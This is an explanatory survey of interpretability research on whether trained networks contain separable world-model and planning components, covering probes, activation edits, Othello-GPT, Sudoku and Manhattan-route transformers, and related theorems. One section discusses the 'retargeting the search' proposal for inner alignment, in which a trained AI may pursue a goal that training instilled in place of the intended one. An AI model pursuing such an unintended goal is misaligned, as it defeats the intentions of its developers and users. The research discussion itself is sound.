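# Whether end-to-end trained networks develop separable world-model and planning modules

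## What would count as separate world-model and planning modules?

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. For a whole layer the calculation fits on one line:

h = φ(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of incoming numbers, W is the table of weights, b is a list of adjustable constants, φ is the nonlinear function, and h is the layer's output. The numbers in h are the layer's activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

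To train a network, a programmer picks a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network did, and an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower it. In reinforcement learning, that number comes from the rewards an agent collects by acting. Training is end to end when it adjusts all the weights together, from raw input to final output, using one overall objective.

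An engineer programming a maze-solving robot by hand would probably write separate code for the map and the route. End-to-end training doesn't require this division because it rewards good moves, so any division inside the network is a by-product that researchers have to look for afterwards. Whether they find one part that models the world and another that plans depends on both the network and what they mean by "model", "plan" and "part".

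### World models and transition models

"World model" has several meanings in machine learning. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that researchers can test on a network's insides. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, a camera turns it into an input image, and the network turns the image into motor commands. Cut the network at some layer, and call the activations there Z. Z contains a world model if a simple function g, for instance a linear one, takes those activations to a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. In symbols, for every state w of the world,

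g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w)

where α is the camera, f₁ the network up to the cut, and φ₁ the "modelling function" that a person would use to get from the room to the floor plan. In practice the equality only has to hold approximately. The word "simple" carries a lot of weight here, because with no limit on g and φ₁ almost anything would qualify.

Three further conditions screen out trivial cases. The model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute the floor plan directly from the camera image. It is "emergent" only if the output does not already contain the floor plan, because the task would then have forced the network to compute it. It is "causal" only if it affects what the network does. High accuracy on a task is not enough to meet any of these conditions. As Li and colleagues point out, a lookup table of move sequences could correctly predict every tic-tac-toe position, but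 it would be odd to say that the table has a model of the game.

Their definition covers the state of the world and deliberately leaves out the effects of actions. A planner needs those too. A transition model takes a state s and an action a and returns the state that follows, T(s, a). Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, spell out what a faithful one inside a network would have to do. Write r for the map from true states to activations and T̂ for the network's own transition rule. Then

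T̂(r(s), a) = r(T(s, a))

so that predicting inside the network gives the same activations as acting in the world and looking again. They also require that r never send two different states to the same activations.

A system can represent the current state perfectly and still predict the next one badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated this on a simulated task, swinging up a pole hinged to a cart, by giving a planning program the exact state but a noisy transition model. Adding noise lowered the reward, but classifiers and regressions that read the state off the representation scored perfectly however much noise was added. A finding that a network "represents the board" therefore doesn't establish that it can also predict how the board will change, which a planner would need from a world model.

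### Planning and its cheaper substitutes

A value function estimates how good a state, an action or a plan is for the agent's objective. Planning applies such estimates to imagined futures. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions; it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences; and the plans must influence what it does. They wrote these conditions for model-free agents, which have no built-in world model or search procedure. Systems such as MuZero, by contrast, are designed with both a component that learns a model and a program that searches with it.

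Behavior that looks like planning could fall short of this. A heuristic is a rule that maps features of the present situation to an action without working out the consequences, such as "if the exit is to the right and the way is clear, go right." An agent with enough subtle heuristics can seem to plan ahead. Look-ahead is the use of information about future moves to choose the present one. It goes beyond heuristics but is still weaker than planning, since an agent may use one likely continuation without comparing it with another.

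Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a study of a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. A network might therefore hold a plan and act on it without searching. Finding a plan inside a network meets Bush and colleagues' requirement that plans exist, but a researcher still has to show where the network evaluates plans.

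### Separate parts, when people build them

A conventional chess engine shows the division in its clearest form. It stores the position, it has code for the rules, it has an evaluation function E that scores a position for the player whose turn it is, and it has a search routine. In its plainest version the search computes

v₀(s) = E(s)

v_d(s) = the largest value, over legal moves a, of −v_{d−1}(T(s, a))

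The engine searches d moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and passes the scores back up the tree. The minus sign reflects that what is good for the opponent is bad for the player to move. T is the transition model, E is the value function, and the recursion is the planner.

T and the recursion can each fail or change alone. If a bug in T lets bishops jump over pawns, the engine will misjudge the future and play badly. If a bug in the recursion makes it pick the lowest score, the engine will also play badly, but T will still return the right position after every move. A programmer can also reuse T in a website that checks whether players' moves are legal. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, describes world models as descriptive and planners as normative. Either can be replaced while the other stays the same. The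 survey adds that conflating the two hides whether a failure comes from wrong dynamics or a wrong objective.

Roles are not yet parts, though. A network can perform both roles with one tangled set of weights.

### Three senses of "separate"

A network has structural modularity when its units (also called neurons) form groups with dense connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. Researchers can measure this from the weights alone, without running the network.

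Functional modularity means that some intervention disrupts one function and spares another. It can't be determined from the wiring alone, because two weakly connected clusters might each do half of the mapping and half of the route-finding, and a network with no visible clusters might still have neurons whose loss impairs only one of these functions.

There is also separation by direction. The activations of a layer with n neurons make up a point in a space of n dimensions, and a variable may occupy a set of directions in that space, a subspace, that cuts across all the neurons. Two neurons are enough to see how. Let m stand for something about the map and p for something about the plan, and suppose that the activations are

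a₁ = m + p

a₂ = m − p

Each neuron mixes the world-model variable m and the planning variable p, with a₁ = m + p and a₂ = m − p. Deleting either neuron leaves only a sum or a difference, from which neither variable can be recovered. But (a₁ + a₂)/2 gives m, and (a₁ − a₂)/2 gives p, so erasing the direction (1, 1) removes m and leaves p unchanged. Whether the two variables look separable therefore depends on whether a researcher examines individual neurons or directions.

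The clean split between m and p is only limited evidence of separate modules, because it concerns where the network stores the two results. The same weights might have computed both, in which case the network has separate variables but no separate machinery. Much of the disagreement over whether networks contain modules comes from this difference between storing results separately and computing them separately.

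### Probes, patching and ablation

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen variable from a network's activations. The usual kind is linear. It has a list of numbers w_k for each possible answer k and scores that answer by the dot product w_k · g, where g is the list of activations. If a probe does well, either the activations contain the variable in an accessible form or the probe has computed the variable itself. To guard against the second possibility, Bush and colleagues train identical probes on the raw observation and check that they do much worse. Li and colleagues describe another control, in which a random function replaces the network's early layers.

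A probe can miss information that a network contains if the information is in a format the probe can't read. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scrambled the state of the cart and pole with an invertible nonlinear function, linear probes read it poorly, but nonlinear ones still recovered all of it. Larger probes can read more formats, but they are also better at computing the answer themselves when the network hasn't.

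A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Li and colleagues point out that a network's activations could have two parts, with the world model in one and the rest of the network using only the other. Taufeeque and colleagues found something close to this in an agent that plays Sokoban. They trained a probe to read, for each square of the board, the direction in which the agent would next move from it. The probe scored 72.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. But when they edited the activations to change the probe's reading, the agent's action changed to match in only 7.1% of cases on average.

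Activation patching directly tests whether a network uses the information in an activation. A researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and observes the output. If the output shifts towards that of the first run, later parts of the network rely on something in that activation. How precisely the researcher can identify that information depends on how well the two inputs were matched. If they differ in both the position of a wall and the length of the best route, the researcher cannot tell from the patch which difference mattered.

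A researcher can also set activations by hand. Li and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment on a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the reviewer's mood. Fixing that neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made the text positive. The neuron therefore had a causal effect on the output, although mood alone does not determine the next character. Such edits can push a network into states that never occur in normal operation. Taufeeque and colleagues found that strong edits made their agent act at random. They suspect that editing a single square failed in some cases because the activations for other squares still conflicted with the edit.

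Ablation tests which components a network depends on by removing one, or fixing it at zero or at its average value, and seeing what fails. However, a value of zero may be as unnatural as any hand-written edit, and the failure may come from general disruption. If nothing fails, that does not prove the component was unused, because another one may do the same job.

### Four tests, and a maze agent to try them on

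Together these methods yield four tests, each asking for more than the one before.

1. Readout: a simple probe recovers the variable from the activations, and does so better than from the raw input.
2. Use: changing the variable inside the network changes behaviour in the way that the new value calls for.
3. Selective damage: removing a component ruins one function and leaves another standing.
4. Reuse: the component goes on working with a different goal, or with a different planner attached.

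Tests of readout and use show that a network performs a role, but a network without separate parts could pass both. Evidence for separate parts therefore has to come from selective damage and reuse.

Suppose an agent sees a maze from above and gets a reward for reaching a red square. Some of the floor is ice, where the agent slides until it hits a wall. It outputs its next move and, for any move an experimenter names, a forecast of the square where it would land. Training adjusts all its weights together to reduce the sum of the two errors.

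To test readout, the experimenters train a linear probe on the agent's activations to predict which squares are ice. The probe is accurate, but one trained on the raw image is equally accurate because ice is white in the picture, so this result is uninformative. They then train both probes to predict the square where the agent would land if it moved right. The probe on the activations is far more accurate than the one on the image, so the agent passes the readout test.

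To test whether the agent uses this variable, researchers find a maze where the short route crosses ice and stops next to the red square. They edit the activations so that the probe decodes a landing square further along, in a dead end. An agent that relies on the variable should now take the long way round. If it still crosses the ice, the probe could decode the variable, but the agent wasn't using it to choose a route.

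If a planner relies on a world model's forecasts, damage to the world model should impair both forecasting and route-finding, while damage to the planner should impair only route-finding. The damage test should therefore give a different result from the double dissociation that researchers usually hope for when they look for separate functions in brains or networks, where damage to each part impairs only its own function. The invented figures below show the expected one-sided pattern, with each kind of damage scaled until the agent solves the same share of mazes.

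| State of the network | Landing squares forecast correctly | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 98% | 95% |
| Component A ablated | 52% | 40% |
| Component B ablated | 97% | 40% |
| Random neurons ablated | 85% | 40% |

Component A behaves like a transition model and B like a planner. Scaling the damage so that the agent always solves 40% of mazes helps test another explanation, that route-finding is more delicate than forecasting and fails first whatever is damaged. If that were all, forecast accuracy would fall by about the same amount in every case, but the drop ranges from 1 point to 46. The agent's errors can also test whether A supplied the rule for ice. If it did, an agent with A damaged should still solve mazes without ice, and in mazes with ice it should choose routes that would have worked on ordinary floor.

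Suppose instead that ablating A ruined the forecasts but the agent still solved 95% of its mazes. This would mean that the agent does not use those forecasts to find its way, even though this result and the one for B would together form a perfect double dissociation, which would appear to be better evidence for modules. The agent could be using heuristics or a second copy of the rule for ice.

Most of the networks that researchers study don't output forecasts, so a probe has to read them from the network's activations. In a feedforward network, damage to a late layer cannot change the activations of an earlier one, so forecasts probed from the early layer will survive the damage regardless of what the late layer does. The test is informative only if the damage could have affected the activations that the probe reads.

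Reuse is the most demanding test. Experimenters can change whatever in the network marks the red square as the goal so that it marks a blue square instead, then check whether the agent reaches the blue square. The mazes have to be hard enough that heading straight for the blue square leads to a dead end. Otherwise, an agent that simply turns towards the marked square would pass. Experimenters can also detach the transition model and connect it to an ordinary search program. This is a difficult test because the program feeds each forecast back in as the next starting point, so small errors accumulate. A failure would be hard to interpret, since the transition model may not be a module, or it may be a good one whose outputs are in a format that only the network's own planner can use.

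### Retargeting the search

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Researchers split this into choosing the right target (outer alignment) and getting the trained system to pursue that target instead of some other goal that training happened to instil (inner alignment). In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth proposed to deal with inner alignment by editing the system's internals directly. He assumes that the system develops both an internal concept of something suitable to aim at, such as what the user intends, and a general-purpose search process that can accept different goals. Researchers would then identify both and set the concept as the search process's target.

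Wentworth acknowledges that either assumption may fail, that researchers would probably have to repeat the operation throughout training, and that with a superintelligence a slightly wrong target could be fatal. The proposal also leaves outer alignment unsolved. It needs the network to have a search process that passes the reuse test, because a readable concept of the user's intention would not help if the old goal were built into every rule for choosing actions.

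Critics expect a trained network's planning to depend on its goal, because search is slow without heuristics and heuristics can be specific to one goal. In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish. Its search would serve any goal, but the heuristics that make it fast are about winning. If the goal were to maximise the number of pawns it ever has, those heuristics and its endgame tables would be useless, so Stockfish is less modular than its code suggests. Wentworth replied to a similar objection that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a rough guide from any start to any finish, and a system can generate such heuristics itself by ignoring some of the constraints. The dispute is about how much of a trained network's skill would carry over to other goals.

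*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?*, a small 2025 study, tested the idea on a simple agent in an open-ended toy environment. The agent had goal-directed reflexes that the experimenter could at least partly redirect, but no long-range reasoning that could be directed towards a new goal. A maze agent of that kind would turn towards the blue square and walk into the dead end.

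## Do networks learn a model of their world, or a patchwork of rules?

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next token, or item, in a sequence from the tokens before it. Most language models are transformers, in which every layer computes activations for each position in the sequence and components called attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. Such a network can learn from lists of chess moves without ever being shown a board, even though the state of the board determines which moves are legal. It might learn to work out the state of the board from the moves, or it might learn many rules that are usually right, such as that knights tend to come out early. Games, puzzles and street maps are good tests of which it has learned, because researchers know the true state at every step and can compare it with what they find inside the network.

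### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can therefore change discs several squares away, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

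Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square where a player can put a disc, and nothing in the input indicated that the squares form a grid. They trained one version on games from a set of about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on synthetic games was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

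They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the activations. Linear probes did badly. Even at the best layer of the synthetic version, they were wrong 20.4% of the time, not far below the 26.7% for linear probes on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer brought the error down to 1.7%. The same probes never got below 25.4% on an untrained network, so their extra power can't explain the result by itself.

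To test whether the network used the board state decoded by the probe, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations until the probe decoded a board with one disc's colour reversed. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers still drew on activations from before the edit. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where memorised game sequences would not help, reducing errors from 2.59 to 0.06.

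The failure of the linear probes turned out to be a matter of labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of whether it was black or white. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A disc's colour c, with +1 for black, is then

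c = t × m

A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, and no weighted sum of t and m has the same sign as their product in all four cases. A network that stores t and m along separate directions will therefore seem to have no linear code for colour. With the new labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the synthetic version, compared with 75% with the old ones. Editing also became simpler, since adding a single vector at each layer reversed a disc's ownership. This left 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the earlier method.

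Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves could sometimes be read from an earlier layer than the complete board, and that this happened more often as the game went on. This doesn't fit a network that first works out the board and then reads the legal moves from it. Late in a game most empty squares have discs around them, so a simpler rule might be enough. But editing the board in these late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and some shortcut.

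Both studies examined the same small architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models (GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on the two collections of games. With 2,000 synthetic games, the models predicted illegal moves 34% to 77% of the time. With all of the synthetic games, every model's rate fell below 0.1%. On championship games, no model's rate was below 3.3%. Prior training on human language did not consistently help and often made the models worse.

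Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map that would turn one network's final activations into another's. After this alignment, the activations had cosine similarities of between 69% and 97%, where 100% means the same direction. They regard this as stronger evidence than probes can give that the networks represent the board internally, which seems to overstate the result. The networks in this comparison had learned from only 20,000 games, and those trained on synthetic games still chose an illegal move 27% to 38% of the time. Two networks' activations could also be similar because both encode how far a game has progressed, even if they don't encode the board in the same way. A baseline from untrained networks is needed to show how much of the similarity arises without training.

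### Rules for particular squares

In 2024, interpretability researchers studied the version of Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games. Their best guess was that it computes the board state with a "bag of heuristics". For example, one neuron in an early layer implements this rule: if the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The neuron doesn't apply the rule to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The rule is also unreliable, because it doesn't depend on who owns B4 and C4. When the neuron fires wrongly, later layers correct the result. The decoded state of a square often swings back and forth across the early layers before it settles, as one would expect if many unreliable rules contributed to it.

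The step from board to legal moves looked similar. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detected one or more of the patterns for a single move almost perfectly. Neurons of this kind in three of the later layers covered about three quarters of all patterns. Removing one of them from the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 percentage points on average and hardly affected other moves. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which helps predict which moves are legal because edge and corner squares are rarely legal early in the game.

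The researchers couldn't rule out that a compact algorithm exists alongside these rules. But the architecture does rule out the one a programmer would write, which keeps a board in memory and updates it after each move, because an eight-layer transformer can't run sixty updates one after another. The network finishes computing the board around layer five at every position in the sequence, so the previous move's finished board is available only to later layers, too late to help compute the current one. The network has to reconstruct the board from the whole list of moves in a few steps, and many local rules working in parallel may be close to the best it can do.

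Othello-GPT has both a model of its world and a patchwork of rules. The model is a representation of the board that researchers can read with probes and change with edits, and the network produces and uses it through the patchwork of rules. This is still evidence against separate modules, because although a researcher could remove the board representation, no single place in the network holds Othello's capture rule. The network has many copies of the rule for particular squares, and some of them are wrong.

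### Sudoku, chess and mazes

A network may also represent its world in units that an investigator wouldn't think of first. In Sudoku, a player fills a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on a conventional solver's step-by-step work on 2.7 million puzzles, including its guesses and the steps where it undid them. The transformer got 98.4% of cells and 97.5% of whole grids right on 150,000 held-out puzzles.

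Probes that asked which digit a cell contains reached only 80% accuracy. Probes that asked whether a digit is already present somewhere in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers, for all 27 of these groups and all nine digits. That is the information a solver needs. Let p_row, p_col and p_box be 1 if the digit is already in the cell's row, column or box, and 0 otherwise. The digit can go into an empty cell exactly when

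p_row + p_col + p_box = 0

A linear probe can check a sum, and as expected, probes for which digits could still go into a cell were also perfect. The geometry of these probes suggests that the network combines information from the cell's three groups, which are its row, column and box. If each cell's direction for a digit were the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one for each group, then two cells sharing one group would have a cosine similarity of 1/3, and two cells sharing two groups would have 2/3. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured 0.33 and 0.65, and nearly zero for cells that share no group.

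To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers edited its activations so that the digit it was about to place appeared to be in the cell's row, column and box already. That digit's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability, averaged 16.8 before the edit and fell by up to 25. At the most effective layers, the network's first choice changed in more than 99% of cases, and roughly three quarters of the new choices were legal on the original grid. The edit had therefore removed one option without wrecking the rest of the computation.

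The solving circuit has two stages. Middle-layer attention heads each concentrate on a few rows, columns or boxes and lower the scores of digits already placed in them. Replacing one head's output with its average raised the logits of illegal placements in that head's region by 0.9 to 1.7 and slightly lowered those in a comparison region. In the last layer, 91 neurons detect when a cell has only one possible digit left. Each responds to a single cell and raises the scores of all nine digits there by the same amount. The correct digit almost always has the highest score already, so the neuron effectively determines which cell the network fills. On grids with two such cells, disabling the neuron for one cell cut the probability of that cell's placement by 0.59 and left the other cell's score almost unchanged.

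This damage is selective, as modularity requires, but it separates one cell or region from another, not a world model from a planner. "Fill a cell that has one option left" is a single rule for a human player, but the network has at least one neuron for each of the 81 cells to apply it. When the network has to guess and backtrack, it writes both steps in its output, which means much of the search happens there. Kniazev and Fijalkow studied one network and one kind of edit, and didn't test whether the same circuit would form at other sizes.

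Chess and maze transformers look more like Othello-GPT. Toshniwal and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models trained on chess transcripts predict legal moves with high accuracy, but didn't examine the models' activations. Karvonen (2024) found representations of the board inside chess-playing language models. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found representations of the maze in maze-solving transformers, and Spies and colleagues tested whether such networks use them. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela Chess Zero represents future moves as well as the present board, so it belongs to a different debate.

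### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

Predicting legal moves is weaker evidence for a world model than it appears. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, even though it contains no information about the board.

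They therefore look at whole continuations. Write L(q) for the set of move sequences that are legal from the true state q, and Lᵐ(s) for the set of sequences that the network accepts after it has read the moves s. In practice it accepts a sequence if it gives every token in it more than a small probability, here 1%. The network has recovered the world if

Lᵐ(s) = L(q) for every s that leads to q

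This yields two measures. To measure compression, the experimenters check whether the network accepts the same continuations after two different histories that lead to the same state. To measure distinction, they take histories that lead to different states and check whether the network accepts the continuations that are legal from only one of them.

They applied these measures to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, north-west, east". The networks never received the street map, which had 4,580 intersections. One network was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes from maps with slightly altered distances, and the third on random walks.

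| Training routes | Top prediction is a legal turn | Linear probe reads the intersection | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction, recall (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three networks passed the older tests of whether they had learned the map. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would need flyovers to cross others. Random errors don't explain these streets, because correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to Manhattan.

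The networks also performed badly when forced to take detours. When the experimenters replaced 1% of the turns with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, the shortest-route network's share of valid trips fell from 99% to 66%. With 10% of turns replaced, it fell to 6%. The random-walk network did far better, but only 51% of its trips were valid when three quarters of the turns were replaced.

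For Othello, the result depended on the training games. When two openings led to the same board, the championship version of Othello-GPT usually failed to treat them alike, and it failed immediately when the experimenters forced unusual moves. The synthetic version, in which Nanda and colleagues found the linear board, did well on both measures and kept playing almost perfect games. The 2024 results are therefore hard to use as a general case against world models, though they do count against them in the championship network, the Manhattan networks and, in a further experiment, language models such as GPT-4. GPT-4 solved all of a set of small seating puzzles but scored 0.21 on compression.

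### What carries over to a new task

A year later Vafa and several of the same colleagues asked what a network does when it has to learn something new from a few examples. If it has learned the state of the world, it should generalise in terms of that state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give every state an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, train the network a little further on a small set of labelled inputs, and record its predictions for other inputs. They repeat this with many random labellings. Let ŷ(x) be the predicted label for input x. The two scores are

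R = probability that ŷ(x) = ŷ(x′), when x and x′ lead to the same state

D = 1 − probability that ŷ(x) = ŷ(x′), when x and x′ lead to different states

R measures whether the network gives the same output for inputs that share a state, and D measures whether it gives different outputs for inputs in different states. Both are necessary, since a network that always outputs 0 gets a perfect R but a D of zero.

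On Othello, the networks tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same legal next moves, even when the discs differed. Networks that scored better on the test were also better at learning other tasks that depend on the board.

In the paper's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict orbits in simulated solar systems. It predicted them accurately, even in systems it hadn't encountered. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, but those predictions were poor. The formula they fitted to the predicted forces made no physical sense and changed depending on which part of the data they used.

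Accurate orbits don't require Newton's laws, though. Kepler could predict planetary positions from ellipses without any notion of force, and a network that had learned his description perfectly might also fail this test. The changing formula is stronger evidence against a learned world model, because it suggests that the network had no single law of force. Of the four tests for modules, this is a reuse test, and it is a harsh one. The additional training alters the network and may use whichever feature is easiest to reach, even if a faithful state is stored elsewhere. The results therefore show that these networks didn't readily reuse such a state, but leave open whether they had one.

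### A faithful map with a weak position signal

Two years after the Manhattan study, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined its random-walk network, which they call TaxiGPT, and found an accurate map inside it (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026). For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations from the moments when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average to get a direction in activation space. With these directions, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

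To test whether the network uses its representation of the taxi's position, the researchers made an edit they call teleportation. They chose two intersections that each lead to the same destination in one turn, but by different turns. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the other's. In 200 such scenes, the network then chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in 8% of scenes when the researchers used directions for random intersections.

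The network chooses turns by combining two signals. The direction for the current intersection raises the scores of legal turns. A separate set of directions, the "goal compass", encodes the destination's bearing and raises the scores of turns that lead towards it. When Beckmann and colleagues set the compass to a different bearing, the taxi followed that bearing. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations.

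This is closer than anything in Othello-GPT to the selective damage that would show that a map is separate from whatever uses it. However, the separation is between directions in shared activations, and the part that uses the map follows a heuristic, going roughly towards the destination, rather than planning. A driver with a compass and a list of legal turns can cross much of Manhattan this way without comparing routes.

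Beckmann and colleagues attribute the strange map implied by the network's routes to interference. The network stores more than 4,500 intersection directions in activations with 1,600 dimensions, and most of their variation lies in only 244 of those. The directions can't all be perpendicular, so a signal for one intersection partly activates others. This overlapping storage, called superposition, does little harm while the signal for the true position is strong. But Vafa's test used destinations a median of 32 turns away, compared with 9 in training. Deep into a ride, the network could still be far from its destination, which almost never happened in training, and the position signal became weak. The signal for a wrong intersection could then dominate and promote a turn that didn't exist at the real one. Only 8.5% of rides contained an illegal turn, but across thousands of rides, those turns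 were enough to add impossible streets to the implied map.

The compression result has a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes that led to the same place, including 94 pairs that had failed the test. In every pair, the network's activations identified the correct shared intersection after both routes, and the failures arose later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same but lengthened the continuations by moving the destination further away, the compression score dropped from 0.98 to 0.17.

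If the map is good but the position signal is weak, strengthening the signal should help. The researchers added the correct intersection's direction after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, the share of detour trips that succeeded rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support their explanation. But more than a quarter of detour trips still failed and compression stayed well below 1, so the weak position signal may not be the only problem.

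The study also makes the bias towards legal moves look less like a flaw. In TaxiGPT, intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions. If the network confuses two of them, the turn it picks is likely to be legal anyway, and it can recover its position from the previous few turns. A network can therefore group states by their legal moves, as Vafa and colleagues found in 2025, and still tell the individual states apart.

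The evidence for a good map does not extend to the two networks trained on shortest routes. At the 90% standard, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other. The 2024 linear probes scored 91% and 92%, but those figures are shares of examples, so they give more weight to places that many routes pass through. Both networks do have a working goal compass. The network that found the shortest route 97% of the time thus seems to have done so with a poor map, which makes it one of the clearest cases in this literature of skill without a good world model. The critics were right about these two networks, but their conclusion was wrong, or at least premature, for the one trained on random walks.

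### What theory guarantees

Two theorems from 2025 address when a network or agent must have a world model. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang et al.) proves that a network will recover the latent variables, the hidden quantities that generate the data, under certain conditions. The main ones are that the network learns many tasks together and that its training favours functions of low degree. For variables that are either +1 or −1, any function can be written as a sum of products, and its degree is the number of variables in the largest product.

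A small example shows why many tasks help. Suppose the hidden variables are z₁ and z₂, but the input shows

x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₁ × z₂

If the only task is to output z₁ × z₂, the network can copy x₂ and doesn't need to represent z₂. If it also has to output z₁ and z₂ on other tasks, it must compute x₁ × x₂ to get z₂. It can then reuse z₂ in every further task that depends on it, whereas rebuilding z₂ from the input each time would require functions of higher degree. The theorem uses this kind of saving to guarantee that the network recovers the hidden variables, but only for two-valued variables and networks with the right bias, and the result is sensitive to architecture. The theorem also doesn't show that a world model is separable, because a network could recover every hidden variable in activations that all its other computations share.

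*General Agents Contain World Models*, by Richens and colleagues, shows that one can work out a world's transition probabilities from an agent's choices alone. The result applies to worlds with finitely many, fully visible states, and to agents that can pursue a wide range of goals, including long sequences of steps, almost as well as possible.

The method resembles offering someone a series of bets. Suppose we want the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. We give the agent a choice of two goals, which are to try the action n times and arrive in s′ at most k times, or to try it n times and arrive there more than k times. We word the goals so that the agent's first move reveals its choice. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. As k rises from zero, the agent should switch from "more than k" to "at most k" when k is close to nP. If it switches at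 k = 30 with n = 100, then P is about 0.3. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable and the goals get longer. There is no such guarantee for agents that only pursue immediate outcomes.

The proof doesn't examine the agent's internals, so it can't show that the model occupies a part of the network. The bets would extract accurate transition probabilities even from a lookup table that lists the right action for every state and goal, although no entry in the table is a prediction. The theorem also doesn't apply to Othello-GPT or TaxiGPT, because neither can pursue the range of goals it requires.

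### The present state and the next one

Most of these studies found a representation of the present state: the Othello board in both early studies, the boards and mazes in the other game-playing transformers, and the digits in Sudoku's rows, columns and boxes. Yuan and Søgaard offer at most indirect evidence of such a representation. When they asked their networks for two moves in a row, the error rate rose from below 0.1% to between 2.8% and 6.2%, even for networks trained on all the synthetic games. This tests only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether anything inside the networks predicts the board after a move.

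Nanda and colleagues came a little closer to finding a representation of a transition, meaning the change a move makes to the board. Linear probes on Othello-GPT could identify which discs the latest move had captured, with an F1 score of up to 97 out of 100. Subtracting the "captured" direction for one disc changed the predicted moves largely as expected, with 0.49 errors per position compared with 1.69 without the edit. But the probes identified the effects of a move already played, and planning requires the same information about moves that have not been played.

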